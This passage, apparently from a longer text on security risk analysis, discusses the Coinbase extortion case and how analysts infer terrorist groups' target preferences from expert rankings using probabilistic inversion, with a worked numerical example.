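In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer records and had then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase said the thieves wanted the records to impersonate the company and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. It refused to pay, and estimated in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that repairs and repayments to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

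Coinbase could have valued the records at $20 million or more and still refused to pay, because paying would not have undone the theft and the company had no way to check that the criminals had deleted their copies. The demand doesn't show what the records were worth to the criminals, who could also profit from them by deceiving customers.

A large gap between a ransom and a loss does not show that the two sides would choose different nodes, because their values may differ only in scale. Comparing the last two cases is more suggestive. UnitedHealth paid $22 million and Coinbase did not pay the $20 million demanded of it, but UnitedHealth's loss was about 8 to 17 times Coinbase's. The comparison is limited, because the criminals and victims were different and a demand is not equivalent to a payment. Measuring disagreement properly would require the values that one attacker and one defender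 put on the same set of nodes.

### Asking experts what attackers want

Analysts who can't infer an attacker's values from past attacks can ask people who study the attackers. These experts may find it easier to say which of two targets a group would prefer than to say that fame accounts for 60 percent of a target's appeal. Wang and Bier therefore asked experts for rankings and inferred the weights from them.

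Suppose a target's value to a terrorist group is

a_i = w × fame_i + (1 − w) × deaths_i

where w is the weight on fame, and analysts have scored three targets from 0 to 1.

| Target | Fame | Deaths | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w |
| Stadium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Station | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4w |

If an expert ranks the landmark above the stadium and the stadium above the station, that ranking implies that w is above 0.57. A ranking with the stadium first implies that w is between 0.5 and 0.57. If 60 percent of experts give the first ranking and 40 percent the second, an analyst can look for a probability distribution that puts 60 percent of its weight above 0.57 and 40 percent between 0.5 and 0.57. This technique, called probabilistic inversion, produces the kind of prior a defender needs when it doesn't know the attacker's values.

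Some rankings are not consistent with any weight. An expert might put the landmark first, the station second and the stadium last. Preferring the landmark to the station requires w to be above 0.55, but preferring the station to the stadium requires it to be below 0.5. The expert may have made a mistake, or may know something the scores omit, such as the group's history of attacking railways. Wang and Bier's approach allows for an unobserved attribute of this kind, so analysts don't have to discard the ranking.

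Analysts can check the weights w by estimating them with one target left out, then predicting where the experts will rank that target. They can also compare experts with different backgrounds. Both checks test whether the weights describe the experts' opinions, but not whether the experts are right about the attackers. Specialists who have read the same reports could all make the same mistake.

Comparing the estimates with later attacks is a more direct test, but protection is again a problem. A group that most wants to hit the landmark may attack the station because the landmark has guards, so analysts have to multiply each estimated value by the chance of success before they predict an attack. Large attacks are also too rare for analysts to tell a weight of 0.55 from one of 0.65. Holt and Palfrey could compare their laboratory estimates with the true payoffs because they had set those payoffs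 themselves, but analysts don't have a terrorist group's true payoffs for comparison.
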